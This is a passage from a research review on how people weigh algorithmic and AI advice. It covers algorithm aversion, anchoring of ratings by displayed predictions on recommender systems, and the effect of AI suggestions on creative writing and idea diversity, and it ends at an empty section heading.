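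Bogert also argues that overconfidence has confounded much of the research, and therefore compares algorithms with crowds. In a series of experiments that included a creative task, participants saw identical advice attributed to either an algorithm or a crowd. Crowds are a realistic alternative to algorithms because online reviews now cover almost everything people buy. Crowds may also be particularly persuasive on questions of taste. Bogert cites a 1998 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that majorities had more influence on preference tasks than on tasks with a demonstrable answer.

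Other studies have compared algorithms with friends or professionals. Logg and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sinha and Swearingen, in which people relied on friends over recommender systems for books and films, and a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor more often than a computer. These comparisons can't isolate a reaction to machines, because friends and doctors also differ from an algorithm in the information they have. Logg and colleagues also think it may be reasonable to prefer a close friend's advice on a matter of taste.

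People also ask friends for recommendations for reasons other than accuracy. A friend who suggests a film will probably want to talk about it afterward, and that may matter more than a slightly better prediction.

The human adviser's expertise also seems to matter. Antoniou cites Turel and Kalhan (2023), who found that people had an implicit bias against AI, which was stronger when the alternative was a human expert than when it was someone like themselves. This could explain part of the difference between the 2019 studies. Logg and colleagues' human advice came from anonymous participants in earlier studies, while readers of a dating ad probably imagined a professional.

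People who consider themselves experts may reject advice from any source. Logg and colleagues compared 301 ordinary participants with 70 US national security professionals on a set of forecasts and estimates. The ordinary participants gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and were less accurate than the ordinary participants when the advice came from an algorithm. Similarly, an experienced music critic who ignores a streaming service's recommendations may also ignore recommendations from people.

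### Beliefs about machines and feelings

Castelo and colleagues argue that people are averse to algorithmic advice on subjective tasks because they believe machines are capable of logic but not of emotion or intuition. To test this, they asked participants to forecast the same stock index with an algorithm's help, but told some that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive prices. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second.

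Other participants first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Their reliance was similar however the task was described, between 0.36 and 0.40. Varying the description of a task gives better evidence than comparing dating with finance, because those two tasks differ in many ways besides how subjective they seem.

Describing dating as a matter of objective data can also make people more interested in algorithmic advice. In an experiment described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Castelo and colleagues ran two more Facebook ads for algorithmic dating advice. One only mentioned the advice, while the other added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best basis for choosing whom to date. More people clicked on the second ad.

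This is a cheap way for a company to attract customers, but it isn't clearly an improvement for them, since the extra sentence made the algorithm more appealing without making its matches any better. Castelo and colleagues also report that people are less convinced by evidence of an algorithm's superior performance when they see the task as subjective. This could be prejudice, but it could also be a sensible response to an unclear claim. If an algorithm is described as 90% accurate at recommending partners, a customer may reasonably wonder whether it was predicting first dates, marriages or happiness.

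Longoni and Cian attribute their results to a similar belief, that AI is better at judging practical qualities and humans at judging pleasurable ones. Darden, Cian's business school, notes that this belief may be wrong. Longoni and Cian weakened the effect with a consider-the-opposite exercise, which prompts people to think of ways their first judgment could be wrong. This suggests that the preference doesn't come from dislike of machines alone, because thinking harder about their competence shouldn't change that dislike much.

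They also found that people who wanted something practical turned away from AI if the recommendation had to match their unique preferences. Shoppers apparently think algorithms give advice suited to the average customer. This view is strange, because the main purpose of recommender systems is to tell one customer's taste from another's, but it is roughly right for new users.

In *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020), Longoni and Cian report that involving a human removed consumers' resistance to AI recommendations. Consumers liked a recommender combining AI with a human as much as a human alone. This finding is about preference and doesn't show that the combination gave better advice.

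People's experience with algorithms could matter as much as their general beliefs. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the phrase "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. They found that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was more accurate than the human alternative. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in that paper who hadn't seen any mistakes usually preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Participants in Logg and colleagues' own studies also got no feedback.

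Anyone who uses a recommender for songs or jokes learns within minutes whether a recommendation was good. If an algorithm is right 61% of the time and its errors are independent, a user has a 92% chance of seeing at least one error in the first five predictions. A friend would make slightly more mistakes, but Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forgive human errors more easily. Experiments that stop before participants hear the song may therefore overestimate how willing people are to keep taking an algorithm's advice.

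### How a recommendation is explained

Yeomans and colleagues observed an aversion to algorithmic recommendations, partly because people felt that a human's way of recommending was easier to understand. Explaining how the algorithm works might therefore help, but Bogert notes that people don't follow a machine-learning model's predictions more when its process is clear than when it is hidden. Seeing how a model works may matter less than getting an explanation that gives people a reason to expect they will like the result.

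Gai and Klesse (2019), in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, compared two short explanations for the same kind of recommendation, one referring to other users ("People who like this also like…") and the other to the item ("Similar to this item"). Many recommender systems use both kinds of information, so a company can often truthfully give either explanation.

They first worked with a media company that publishes articles on social science research on the Chinese app WeChat. The company placed recommendations at the end of its main article each weekday. On average, 0.72% of readers clicked when the explanation for them referred to other readers, and 0.51% when it referred to the type of article. A survey of 780 subscribers found a difference that may explain this. Both explanations conveyed that the articles were similar, but the one about readers also made people somewhat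 more likely to think that the company had matched them with others of similar taste.

A second field experiment gave weaker evidence for the effect, with click rates of 1.01% and 0.88%. The difference was statistically significant only after Gai and Klesse controlled for the articles' publication year and excluded one article with an extremely high click rate.

An online experiment with 403 people and 50 paintings examined who responds to such explanations. Participants marked the paintings they liked and could then click to see another. Mentioning other people in the explanation raised the click rate among participants who never, seldom or sometimes visited art museums, but made no significant difference among frequent visitors. Frequent visitors also clicked less, whichever explanation they saw.

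This fits the simulations by Analytis and colleagues using joke ratings, in which following the crowd worked best for most beginners. A frequent museum visitor has little reason to think that a stranger who liked the same seascape shares their general taste. Gai and Klesse found that the advantage of mentioning other people also shrank when the first item was unattractive, and reversed when participants learned that the other customers were from a different age group.

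The experiments did not compare algorithms with human advisors, and they measured clicks rather than enjoyment. Still, they show that people may respond well to an algorithm when they see it as a way to learn from people like themselves. Collaborative filtering does work this way, so companies that describe it as advice from similar customers are arguably more accurate than experimenters who just call it an algorithm.

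### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 found aversion on average or under most conditions, but neither divides tasks simply into subjective and objective. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favorable (Cohen's d = −0.21). If the responses follow bell curves, a random person from the AI group would respond less favorably than one from the comparison group about 56% of the time (50% would mean no aversion).

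The size of the effect depended on the domain and on what researchers called the AI, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance is often an artifact of how researchers study it. The Facebook dating ads are an exception, since that experiment was highly realistic and still found a very large difference.

The other meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), sorts the tasks in a more useful way. According to MIT Sloan, it covers over 160 studies with more than 80,000 participants, and coders rated each study's task on how capable AI seemed and how much personalization the task required. Coauthor Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people appreciate AI only if they see it as more capable than humans and see personalization as unnecessary. Otherwise, they show aversion (d = −0.50).

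This accounts for many of the results better than subjectivity does. People tend to prefer AI for estimating the period of a painting, a question about art that has the same answer for everyone, as does a question about chart positions. The right dating advice or joke depends on the person, and so does the right coat if the shopper wants one that suits them. The attraction experiment fits less well, because participants had to predict one particular person's reactions and still gave the algorithm more weight. Perhaps people think personalization matters more when the advice is for them.

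Newer experiments with LLMs have not consistently found aversion. In March 2025, Antoniou had 349 people in the UK judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct, paying them £0.50 for each correct judgment. All participants saw the same answers, but some read that economists had written them, others read that AI chatbots had, and a control group learned nothing about the source. The number of answers participants marked correct minus the number they marked incorrect did not differ significantly between the economist and chatbot groups, on objective or subjective questions.

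But the subjective questions were about economic policy and similar matters of judgment, and each had an official answer that at least 70% of academic economists agreed on. Participants were trying to identify the experts' view and had no financial reason to give their own. They could also read every answer in full, which, according to Antoniou's own model, reduces the influence of beliefs about the source.

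The experiment was also too small to rule out the average effect that Zehnle and colleagues found (d = −0.21). On the subjective questions, 67 people saw the human label and 68 saw the chatbot label. With groups of that size, a standard test would detect an effect that small only about 23% of the time. The result is reasonable evidence against a large aversion to chatbot answers, but only weak evidence against a small one.

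*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) suggests that people respond differently to an LLM on different subjective tasks. Participants answered questions from the SAT (a US college admission test) and worked on a plan, a poem and a personal reflection that drew on their own memories, with or without an assistant called Copilot. They enjoyed every task more with the assistant except the reflection. Enjoyment doesn't show how much they relied on the assistant, since people might accept a lot of help with a task they dislike. Still, if the poem and the reflection both count as subjective, subjectivity can't explain why the assistant made the poem more enjoyable but not the reflection.

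The word researchers use for the advisor may also affect their results. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked eight LLMs trust questions from an earlier human study. When asked directly, the models generally rated humans as more trustworthy than algorithms. They gave the algorithm a higher rating when it was called an "expert algorithm" and a lower one when it was called an "LLM agent". LLMs can't replace human participants, but people may make similar distinctions. If so, a 2019 result about "an algorithm" may not predict how people respond to the same song recommendation from a chatbot they use every day.

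## How recommendations change ratings and tastes

Recommender systems often display their predicted ratings next to the items, and people's own ratings tend to move toward the number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. This is a problem for checking advice about taste against a person's later rating, because the advice may have changed the rating.

Suppose Anna would give a film 3 stars if she watched it without seeing anyone else's opinion. A streaming service wrongly predicts that she will give it 4.5 and shows that number beside the title.

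1. Anna watches the film and, with 4.5 in mind, gives it 3.5.
2. The service compares her rating with its prediction and records an error of one star, although the real error was 1.5.
3. It adds the 3.5 to its data and uses it to predict her ratings of other films and other people's ratings of this one.
4. Some of those predictions are now slightly too high, and the service displays them as well.

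In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues write that ratings biased by recommendations contaminate the system's data, make it look more accurate than it is, and give people a way to manipulate it.

An error in the displayed average can shrink as more people rate. Suppose 100 fake accounts give 5 stars to a film that honest viewers would give 3 on their own, and that each honest viewer moves 35% of the way toward the displayed average. The next 100 viewers give it 3.7, which brings the average down to 4.35. After another 100 viewers, the average is 4.06, whereas it would be 3.67 if viewers had ignored the display. The fake ratings therefore lose influence more slowly than they would if people judged independently.

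### Altered predictions on MovieLens

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether displayed predictions change users' ratings on the film site MovieLens. In one experiment, users rerated films, and some saw a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, users were generally consistent but tended to move toward the altered number, and some changed a negative rating into a positive one or the reverse. In another experiment, users rating films for the first time tended toward the displayed prediction, whether or not the researchers had altered it.

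In *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a university lecture on recommender systems, Sami (2009) reports that 60% of ratings stayed the same when users rated items again. The share rose when users saw an accurate prediction. Displaying a prediction can therefore make people's tastes look more stable than they are.

Users were also dissatisfied with inaccurate predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, concluded that a system that misleads users can gain influence in the short term but loses their trust in the long term. The researchers advised that no recommender is better than a bad one.

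These users had watched the films before the experiment, in some cases perhaps years earlier. Someone who barely remembers a film might reasonably treat the displayed number as a reminder.

### One television episode and a hundred jokes

Adomavicius and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by asking people to rate something new right after watching it. They presented three experiments in 2011 and published a later version in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

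In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most saw a made-up score of 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers presented as a recommender system's prediction of their rating. Some saw it before the episode and others afterward. Another group read that the system was still in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

| When and how participants saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Difference |
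|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The made-up predictions moved ratings by over half a star, except when the system seemed unreliable. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, so it isn't purely a reaction to a number. This is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, and the effects of the confident and tentative predictions differed by 0.45 stars, only about 1.3 times the standard error of that difference.

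The second experiment used a working recommender, which picked an unseen show for each of 197 people. Each person saw the recommender's real prediction, a number 1.5 stars higher, a number 1.5 stars lower, or no prediction. Ratings were 0.52 stars higher in the group shown raised predictions than in the group shown lowered ones, or about 0.17 stars for each star of difference between the displayed predictions, compared with 0.23 in the first experiment.

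In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, 40 of which were shown with a predicted rating. The researchers left ten of these predictions alone and raised or lowered the others by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. The effect was roughly linear, and ratings moved 0.35 stars on average for each star the prediction was altered. But the correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people were barely affected or even moved the other way.

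The joke data also show how a recommender can seem more accurate than it is. When the displayed rating was 1.5 stars too high, people's own ratings rose too, so the error appeared to be only about one star.

For honest predictions, the gain in apparent accuracy seems to be much smaller. The means and standard deviations in the joke experiment imply a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.99 stars when the real prediction was shown and 1.07 when no prediction was shown, a reduction of about 8%. The reduction would have been 35% if people had moved 35% of the way toward every number they saw. In the television experiment with the working recommender, the error did not fall. This may be because a recommender's largest errors involve things people clearly love or hate, and seeing a number does little to change their minds about those.

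### What people will pay and what they buy

The same team then studied prices in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*. Participants said how much they would pay for songs after seeing star ratings that were presented as predictions of their preferences but were random. Each extra star raised the price they named by 12% to 17% on average, according to the researchers' own article, reposted by Low (2018). The effect was similar when the researchers altered real predictions. The ratings still influenced prices when participants had to listen to a sample of each song just before naming a price.

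Actual purchases may be harder to influence. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave 1,107 people, nearly all university students, enough money to buy two songs from a list of ten old American hits that almost none of them knew. One group saw star ratings, another saw download counts, and a third got a recommendation after buying their first song. None of these had any real effect on which songs sold, although participants who saw them listened to more songs. A song's position on the screen did matter, as did making people scroll through the list.

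Participants spent nearly 17 minutes on the task on average, so they had time to form their own opinions. In an earlier experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), people chose among 48 songs they could download for free, and showing them download counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Antenore and colleagues suspect that people rely on such signals when exploring the options takes too much effort.

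However, their experiment doesn't show that false ratings are harmless. The stars and download counts reflected what an earlier group had actually bought, so they mostly led people to songs that would have sold well anyway. A displayed rating could also raise someone's opinion of a song by half a star without making it one of their two favorites.

### Compatibility badges and familiar faces

A system can also influence people by choosing what they see, without displaying a prediction. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) compared this covert influence with open recommendation in four online experiments.

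Participants first took a fake personality test and got a vague report that was the same for everyone. Most thought it described them fairly well, which made the algorithm seem credible. They then saw photographs of fictitious politicians or possible dates, and rated eight of them from 1 to 9 on how willing they would be to vote for or message them. In the open version, four of the eight had a badge reading "+90% compatibility". In the covert version, nobody had a badge, but participants had already seen four of the faces several times for a second each. Which faces got this treatment varied between participants, so differences in attractiveness can't explain the results.

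The table shows how much higher participants rated the promoted faces, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Experiment | Open badge | Repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians (441 people for the badge, 218 for exposure) | 0.56* | 0.11 |
| Dating (280 people) | 0.24 | 0.24* |
| Politicians, final experiment | 0.49* | 0.26 |
| Dating, final experiment | 0.21 | 0.41* |

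Agudo and Matute conclude that open recommendations work better for influencing choices of politicians and covert exposure works better for dating. The best evidence is their final experiment, with 400 people, where the overall pattern was statistically significant. In the earlier dating experiment, the two methods had effects of the same size, and the difference between the groups did not reach significance.

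The badge raised people's ratings by about 0.2 standard deviations in both dating experiments. Neither result was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but getting nearly the same result twice suggests that open recommendations about dating have a small effect rather than none. This also fits the finding by Logg and colleagues that people give weight to an algorithm's predictions of attraction.

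Participants saw only a photograph of each person, and their choices had no consequences. Someone who has read a candidate's platform or had a long conversation with a date would probably be harder to sway. But people on dating apps often decide from a photograph within seconds, and the app's software controls whose faces they keep seeing.

### AI labels on art and AI-made faces

Being told who made something can also change how people judge it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites experiments in which people liked a painting less, and found it less beautiful, profound and valuable, when they were told that AI had made it. People also found music less appealing when it was labeled as AI-made.

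*Beauty Is Human* also analyzes a test in which 11,123 people made 542,208 judgments about whether unlabeled pictures were by humans or AI. The pictures were 24 well-regarded human works and 26 AI-generated ones. The two most often named as favorites were both AI-generated, and even the people with the lowest opinion of AI art picked AI-generated favorites. According to the paper's full title, when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. Believing in a human artist may make a picture more enjoyable, or people who enjoy a picture may assume a human made it. Only experiments that control whether people are told a picture is by a human or AI can separate these explanations.

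AI may affect judgments of faces by changing the faces people see. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people rated AI-generated faces as more attractive than photographed ones. The difference didn't depend on sexual attraction, since women attracted to men rated AI-generated women 1.37 points higher than photographed women, and men attracted to women rated AI-generated men 0.85 points higher than photographed men. In a separate task, people correctly identified a set of especially attractive AI-generated faces as AI-generated in 79% of judgments, so the appeal of these faces didn't depend on people mistaking them for real ones. These ratings don't show how people would respond if an AI system scored a real person's looks.

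### A changed report, a changed experience, or learning

If Anna gives the film 3.5 stars instead of 3, at least three things could have happened. She may have enjoyed it as much as she would have otherwise but reported a higher number. The prediction may have put her in a good mood, so that she enjoyed the film more. Or she may have been unsure what she thought and taken the prediction, which the service had based on her past ratings, as evidence about her own taste.

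If the prediction changes only the rating Anna reports, it makes the service's data less accurate but doesn't affect her evening. If it changes her experience, she may even benefit, as long as she doesn't mind how the change came about. If she learns from the prediction, it helps her if it was accurate and misleads her if it wasn't.

Researchers can tell the three apart by varying when people see the prediction, how reliable it seems, and when they give their rating:

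| Test | If only the report changed | If the experience changed | If the person was learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the prediction only after the viewing | The shift remains | The shift disappears | The shift remains if they are still unsure |
| Call the system unreliable | The shift remains if the number alone causes it | The shift probably shrinks | The shift shrinks |
| Ask again weeks later without the prediction | The shift disappears | The shift remains if they remember the viewing | The shift remains |
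| Compare honest and altered predictions in later choices | Neither affects choices | Both may affect choices | Honest ones improve choices and altered ones worsen them |

In the sitcom experiment, people who saw the prediction only after the episode still shifted their ratings by 0.55 stars. The prediction can't have changed their experience of an episode that had already ended, so a changed report or learning must explain the shift. The extra 0.15 stars among people who saw it beforehand could reflect a changed experience, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The weaker effect of the tentative prediction is some evidence against a purely numerical effect. Adomavicius and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the episode again later, which would have been the best way to separate a changed report from learning.

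When a site changes how it collects ratings, it can be hard to tell whether users' opinions changed or only the way they reported them. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a music platform that made users wait before they could press "dislike", "like" or "super-like". Users became pickier, and their rating habits became more alike. The songs hadn't changed, so the wait seems to have changed how users reported their opinions. But users who have to wait may also hear more of a song before they judge it, which would change their experience of it.

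Another approach is to record what people expect before they watch, as MovieLens did when it collected members' guesses for GroupLens' *MovieLens belief 2024* (2024). An experimenter could collect such a guess, show a prediction that is sometimes randomly altered, ask for a new guess, and then, after the film, collect a rating with no prediction on the screen. The random part contains no information about the person's taste, so if it still raised the final rating, it would probably have changed the experience of watching. If unaltered predictions brought people's guesses closer to their final ratings, those people would have learned something from the predictions.

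The same design could test a chatbot, which usually recommends a film with a paragraph of praise rather than a number. The experimenter could keep the film the same and randomly vary how warmly the chatbot praises it. The experiments on displayed ratings can't show whether a persuasive description has a larger effect than an extra star. Viewers may pay attention to what a description mentions, so it may be more likely than a number to change how they experience the film.

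### Knight's model of taste built by exposure

A system would influence taste through what it plays even if it never displayed a prediction. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight (2026) argues that this influence can make accurate recommendations bad for listeners in the long run. Knight assumes that people need several encounters with an unfamiliar style before they appreciate it, but that too many bore them.

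Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener in 1978 rates each disco track 6 out of 10. Their first hip-hop track gets a 3, and each further track adds 0.25 until the score reaches 8. If a service recommends five hip-hop tracks, the score reaches only 4, and the service will reasonably go back to disco. The listener would have to hear 13 tracks before enjoying hip-hop as much as disco, and 27 before their total enjoyment exceeded what the same number of disco tracks would have given. If the listener also got tired of disco, hip-hop would overtake it sooner.

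The service correctly predicted that the listener wouldn't enjoy the next hip-hop track, but it stopped too early, which Knight calls myopia. Platforms typically test changes for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years.

Knight's other mechanism is more like the rating loop. A platform may treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality, ignoring that its own recommendations made some styles familiar and others stale. It then plays a good style until listeners tire of it, records the lower engagement, and learns to predict accurately the boredom it causes. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a case in which the platform alternates between a good item that it has overplayed and a worse one, and never learns that resting the good item would restore people's enjoyment.

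In the model, a moderate amount of prediction error makes listeners better off over time, because mistakes expose them to unfamiliar styles and give them a break from their favorites. Too much error makes the recommendations nearly random, which leaves listeners worse off. Knight suggests that platforms judge their recommendations over longer periods, track how familiar each listener is with a style, and deliberately recommend more unfamiliar material, rather than simply build worse software.

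These results all come from mathematics and computer simulations, with 1,000 simulated trials and no human participants. Knight cites psychological research for the upside-down U, and the repeated faces in Agudo and Matute's dating experiments are an example of its rising side. But seeing a face five times for one second each is very different from learning to love a genre over several years. The harm a real platform does would depend on how quickly people come to like new styles, how quickly they recover from boredom, and how much they hear elsewhere.

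Hip-hop spread through parties and records while many radio stations played little of it, so listeners can sometimes find music that cautious gatekeepers hold back. Dolan suggests comparing how quickly people tire of a genre on highly personalized services and on services where humans choose the music, or studying streaming data from before and after a service introduced precise targeting. People who choose a personalized service may have had different tastes to begin with, so either comparison would need to account for that.

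## AI suggestions in creative work

Someone who asks a chatbot for a song either plays it or doesn't, but someone who asks for a story ending gets material to work with. Suppose the story is about a lighthouse keeper, and the chatbot writes an ending in which the keeper puts out the lamp on purpose. The writer could respond in at least four ways:

- take the idea but write every sentence themselves;
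- edit the chatbot's draft and keep most of its wording;
- accept completions of half-written sentences one at a time, without ever asking for an ending;
- reject the ending, then find that every alternative they think of still involves the lamp.

Psychologists call the last of these fixation. The suggestion changes the story even though the writer doesn't mean to act on it, so fixation isn't quite reliance. Counting copied characters doesn't detect fixation or borrowed ideas, so researchers have to compare the writer's work with that of people who saw a different suggestion or none.

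*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a research review, describes evidence that an AI partner inspired people and made them more creative on simple tasks, but made them less creative on complex tasks because they fixated on its ideas.

People also leave good AI suggestions unused. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), participants had two minutes to list creative uses for an object such as a tire. One group saw seven ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were free to copy all seven but submitted only about five ideas each, and these scored nearly half a point lower for originality, on a five-point scale, than GPT-4o's. Some participants may have wanted to come up with their own ideas, which is a reasonable aim in a creativity test, though an experimenter who treated the scores as an answer key would call their choices underreliance.

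### How researchers score creative work

Researchers usually define creative work as both novel and useful, and ask judges to rate it. Usefulness needs some adapting for fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked readers how novel, original and rare each story was, and averaged the three ratings into a novelty score. Their usefulness score averaged ratings of how appropriate the story was for its audience, how feasible it would be to turn into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so.

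Doshi and Hauser report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for novelty, which means that a reader who called a story novel usually also called it original and rare. This doesn't show whether different readers agreed about the story. A separate statistic, such as the intraclass correlation, measures agreement between judges. It was at least 0.90 in *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), where pairs of raters scored students' ideas.

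Judges who agree perfectly share a standard, perhaps because someone trained them to apply it, but other judges might share a different one, so even perfect agreement wouldn't make their ratings a ground truth. The results also depend on what the judges are asked. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had people rate product ideas by business students and by GPT-4. The students' ideas scored higher for novelty, but people were more willing to buy GPT-4's. Across all the ideas, novelty and willingness to buy were almost unrelated (r = −0.08), so the better source depends on which one a researcher cares about.

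Some studies use software instead of human judges to score creative work. Kumar and colleagues scored originality with a language model trained on human ratings, and its scores correlate at 0.81 with people's. Because the model predicts what judges would say, its scores have the same limits as judges' opinions, plus some errors of their own.

To measure variety, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between texts A and B is

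distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With only two numbers per text, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2. A group's variety is the average distance between all pairs of texts, or the average distance of each text from the middle of the group. This needs no judges, but it doesn't measure quality at all. A page of nonsense would be a long way from every sensible story.

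### Doshi and Hauser's story experiment

Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the UK and asked each to write an eight-sentence story, suitable for teenagers and young adults, about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to write alone, 100 to a group that could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 to a group that could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary that writers could read but not copy and paste. About 88% of the writers who could ask for ideas did so, and those in the five-idea group requested 2.55 on average.

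Another 600 people then rated about six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered help from an AI system.

| Difference from writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Readers also found the AI-assisted stories more enjoyable and more likely to have a plot twist, though not funnier. The gains were modest, since the 8.1% rise in novelty is only about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale. Writers rated their own stories no higher when they had access to AI ideas, so they either didn't notice the improvement or judged their work by other standards.

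The benefit went mostly to people who scored low on a quick creativity test, which everyone took before the task by listing ten words as different from one another as possible. For low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5%, and ratings of how well written they were by as much as 26.6%. This brought them level with the highest scorers, who gained almost nothing. However, the test is only a rough guide to storytelling ability, and none of the participants was chosen for being a professional writer.

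The increases in similarity were small on a scale of 100, but they equaled 11% and 9% of the range among people who wrote alone, whose similarity scores spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% more similar to a GPT-4 idea than stories by people who wrote alone were. Having five ideas to choose from instead of one improved the ratings but didn't noticeably change how alike the stories were.

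Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI system, but if they all do, readers get a narrower range of stories.

### How every story can improve while variety falls

An invented example shows that this is not a paradox. Three writers plan endings that range from 0 (bleak) to 10 (happy). They all see the same AI suggestion, an ending at 7, and each moves halfway toward it.

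| Writer | Ending alone | Rating alone | Ending with AI | Rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Omar | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Ruth | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Every rating rises, and the average goes from 5 to 6.5. The three distances between the endings shrink from 3, 6 and 9 to 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so their average falls from 6 to 3.

In general, if everyone moves a share *w* of the way toward the same suggestion, the distance between any two people's work shrinks to 1 − *w* of what it was. This *w* is the weight of advice. The formula doesn't include the suggestion's quality, so a brilliant ending reduces variety as much as a mediocre one that people follow equally closely. In practice, the brilliant ending may reduce variety more, because people will probably follow it more closely.

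Someone who reads only Ines's story is better off, but a reader of all three in an anthology gets better stories with less variety. There is no correct way to weigh that gain in quality against the lost variety.

### When the alternative is other people's ideas

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite effect on variety. Their 844 volunteers, many of them readers of a newsletter for creative professionals, suggested a creative use for each of several everyday objects. Before each answer, they saw example ideas. In the control condition, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the others, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote a few or many of the examples.

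The AI examples did not change how original people's ideas were. But people who saw many of them produced a more varied set of ideas as a group than people in the control condition. Seeing only a few had little or no effect, and labeling the examples as AI-generated made no overall difference.

Ashkinaze and colleagues probably reached a different result from Doshi and Hauser because their control conditions differed. Ashkinaze and colleagues passed ideas along chains of 20 responses, and in the chains without AI, the ideas grew more alike as people built on what they had just read. Ideas from ChatGPT interrupted this. People in Doshi and Hauser's control group wrote alone, so they had no shared ideas to make their stories more alike. An AI suggestion may therefore reduce variety when it replaces a person's own first thought and increase it when it replaces an idea that everyone else in the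 group has just heard.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) gives this some support. In that experiment, groups of people, AI systems, or both developed stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only groups started with the most varied stories but lost variety over time. The mixed groups started with less variety, gained the most, and finished with the most varied stories.

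### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did worse by 0.27 standard deviations (Hedges' g) on tasks where people chose among fixed options, and better by 0.19 on tasks where they created something.

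The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48 and only 34 effect sizes were available, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets a person supply the inspiration while the AI system fills in the routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then chooses between the two answers. A writer can also reuse a good sentence from a bad draft, which isn't possible with a wrong diagnosis. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have involved anything like a current chatbot.

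*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) looked only at creative tasks and compared people using AI with people working alone. AI assistance raised the creativity of people's work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered its diversity by 0.86. If scores follow bell curves, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more creative than a random unassisted piece about 58% of the time, and less distinctive about 73% of the time.

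The first figure combines very different results. Laypeople gained 0.65, while people with an academic or business background showed no measurable gain. The average gain for creative writing was only 0.05, so Doshi and Hauser's result may be better than usual for stories.

The second figure, 0.86, rests on only six effect sizes from four studies, and two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser. It also leaves out the large experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which AI ideas increased variety. Holzner and colleagues used that experiment only in a separate comparison of human and AI creativity. Variety normally seems to fall when individuals get ideas from one AI system, but 0.86 is an unreliable estimate of how much.

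### After the assistance ends

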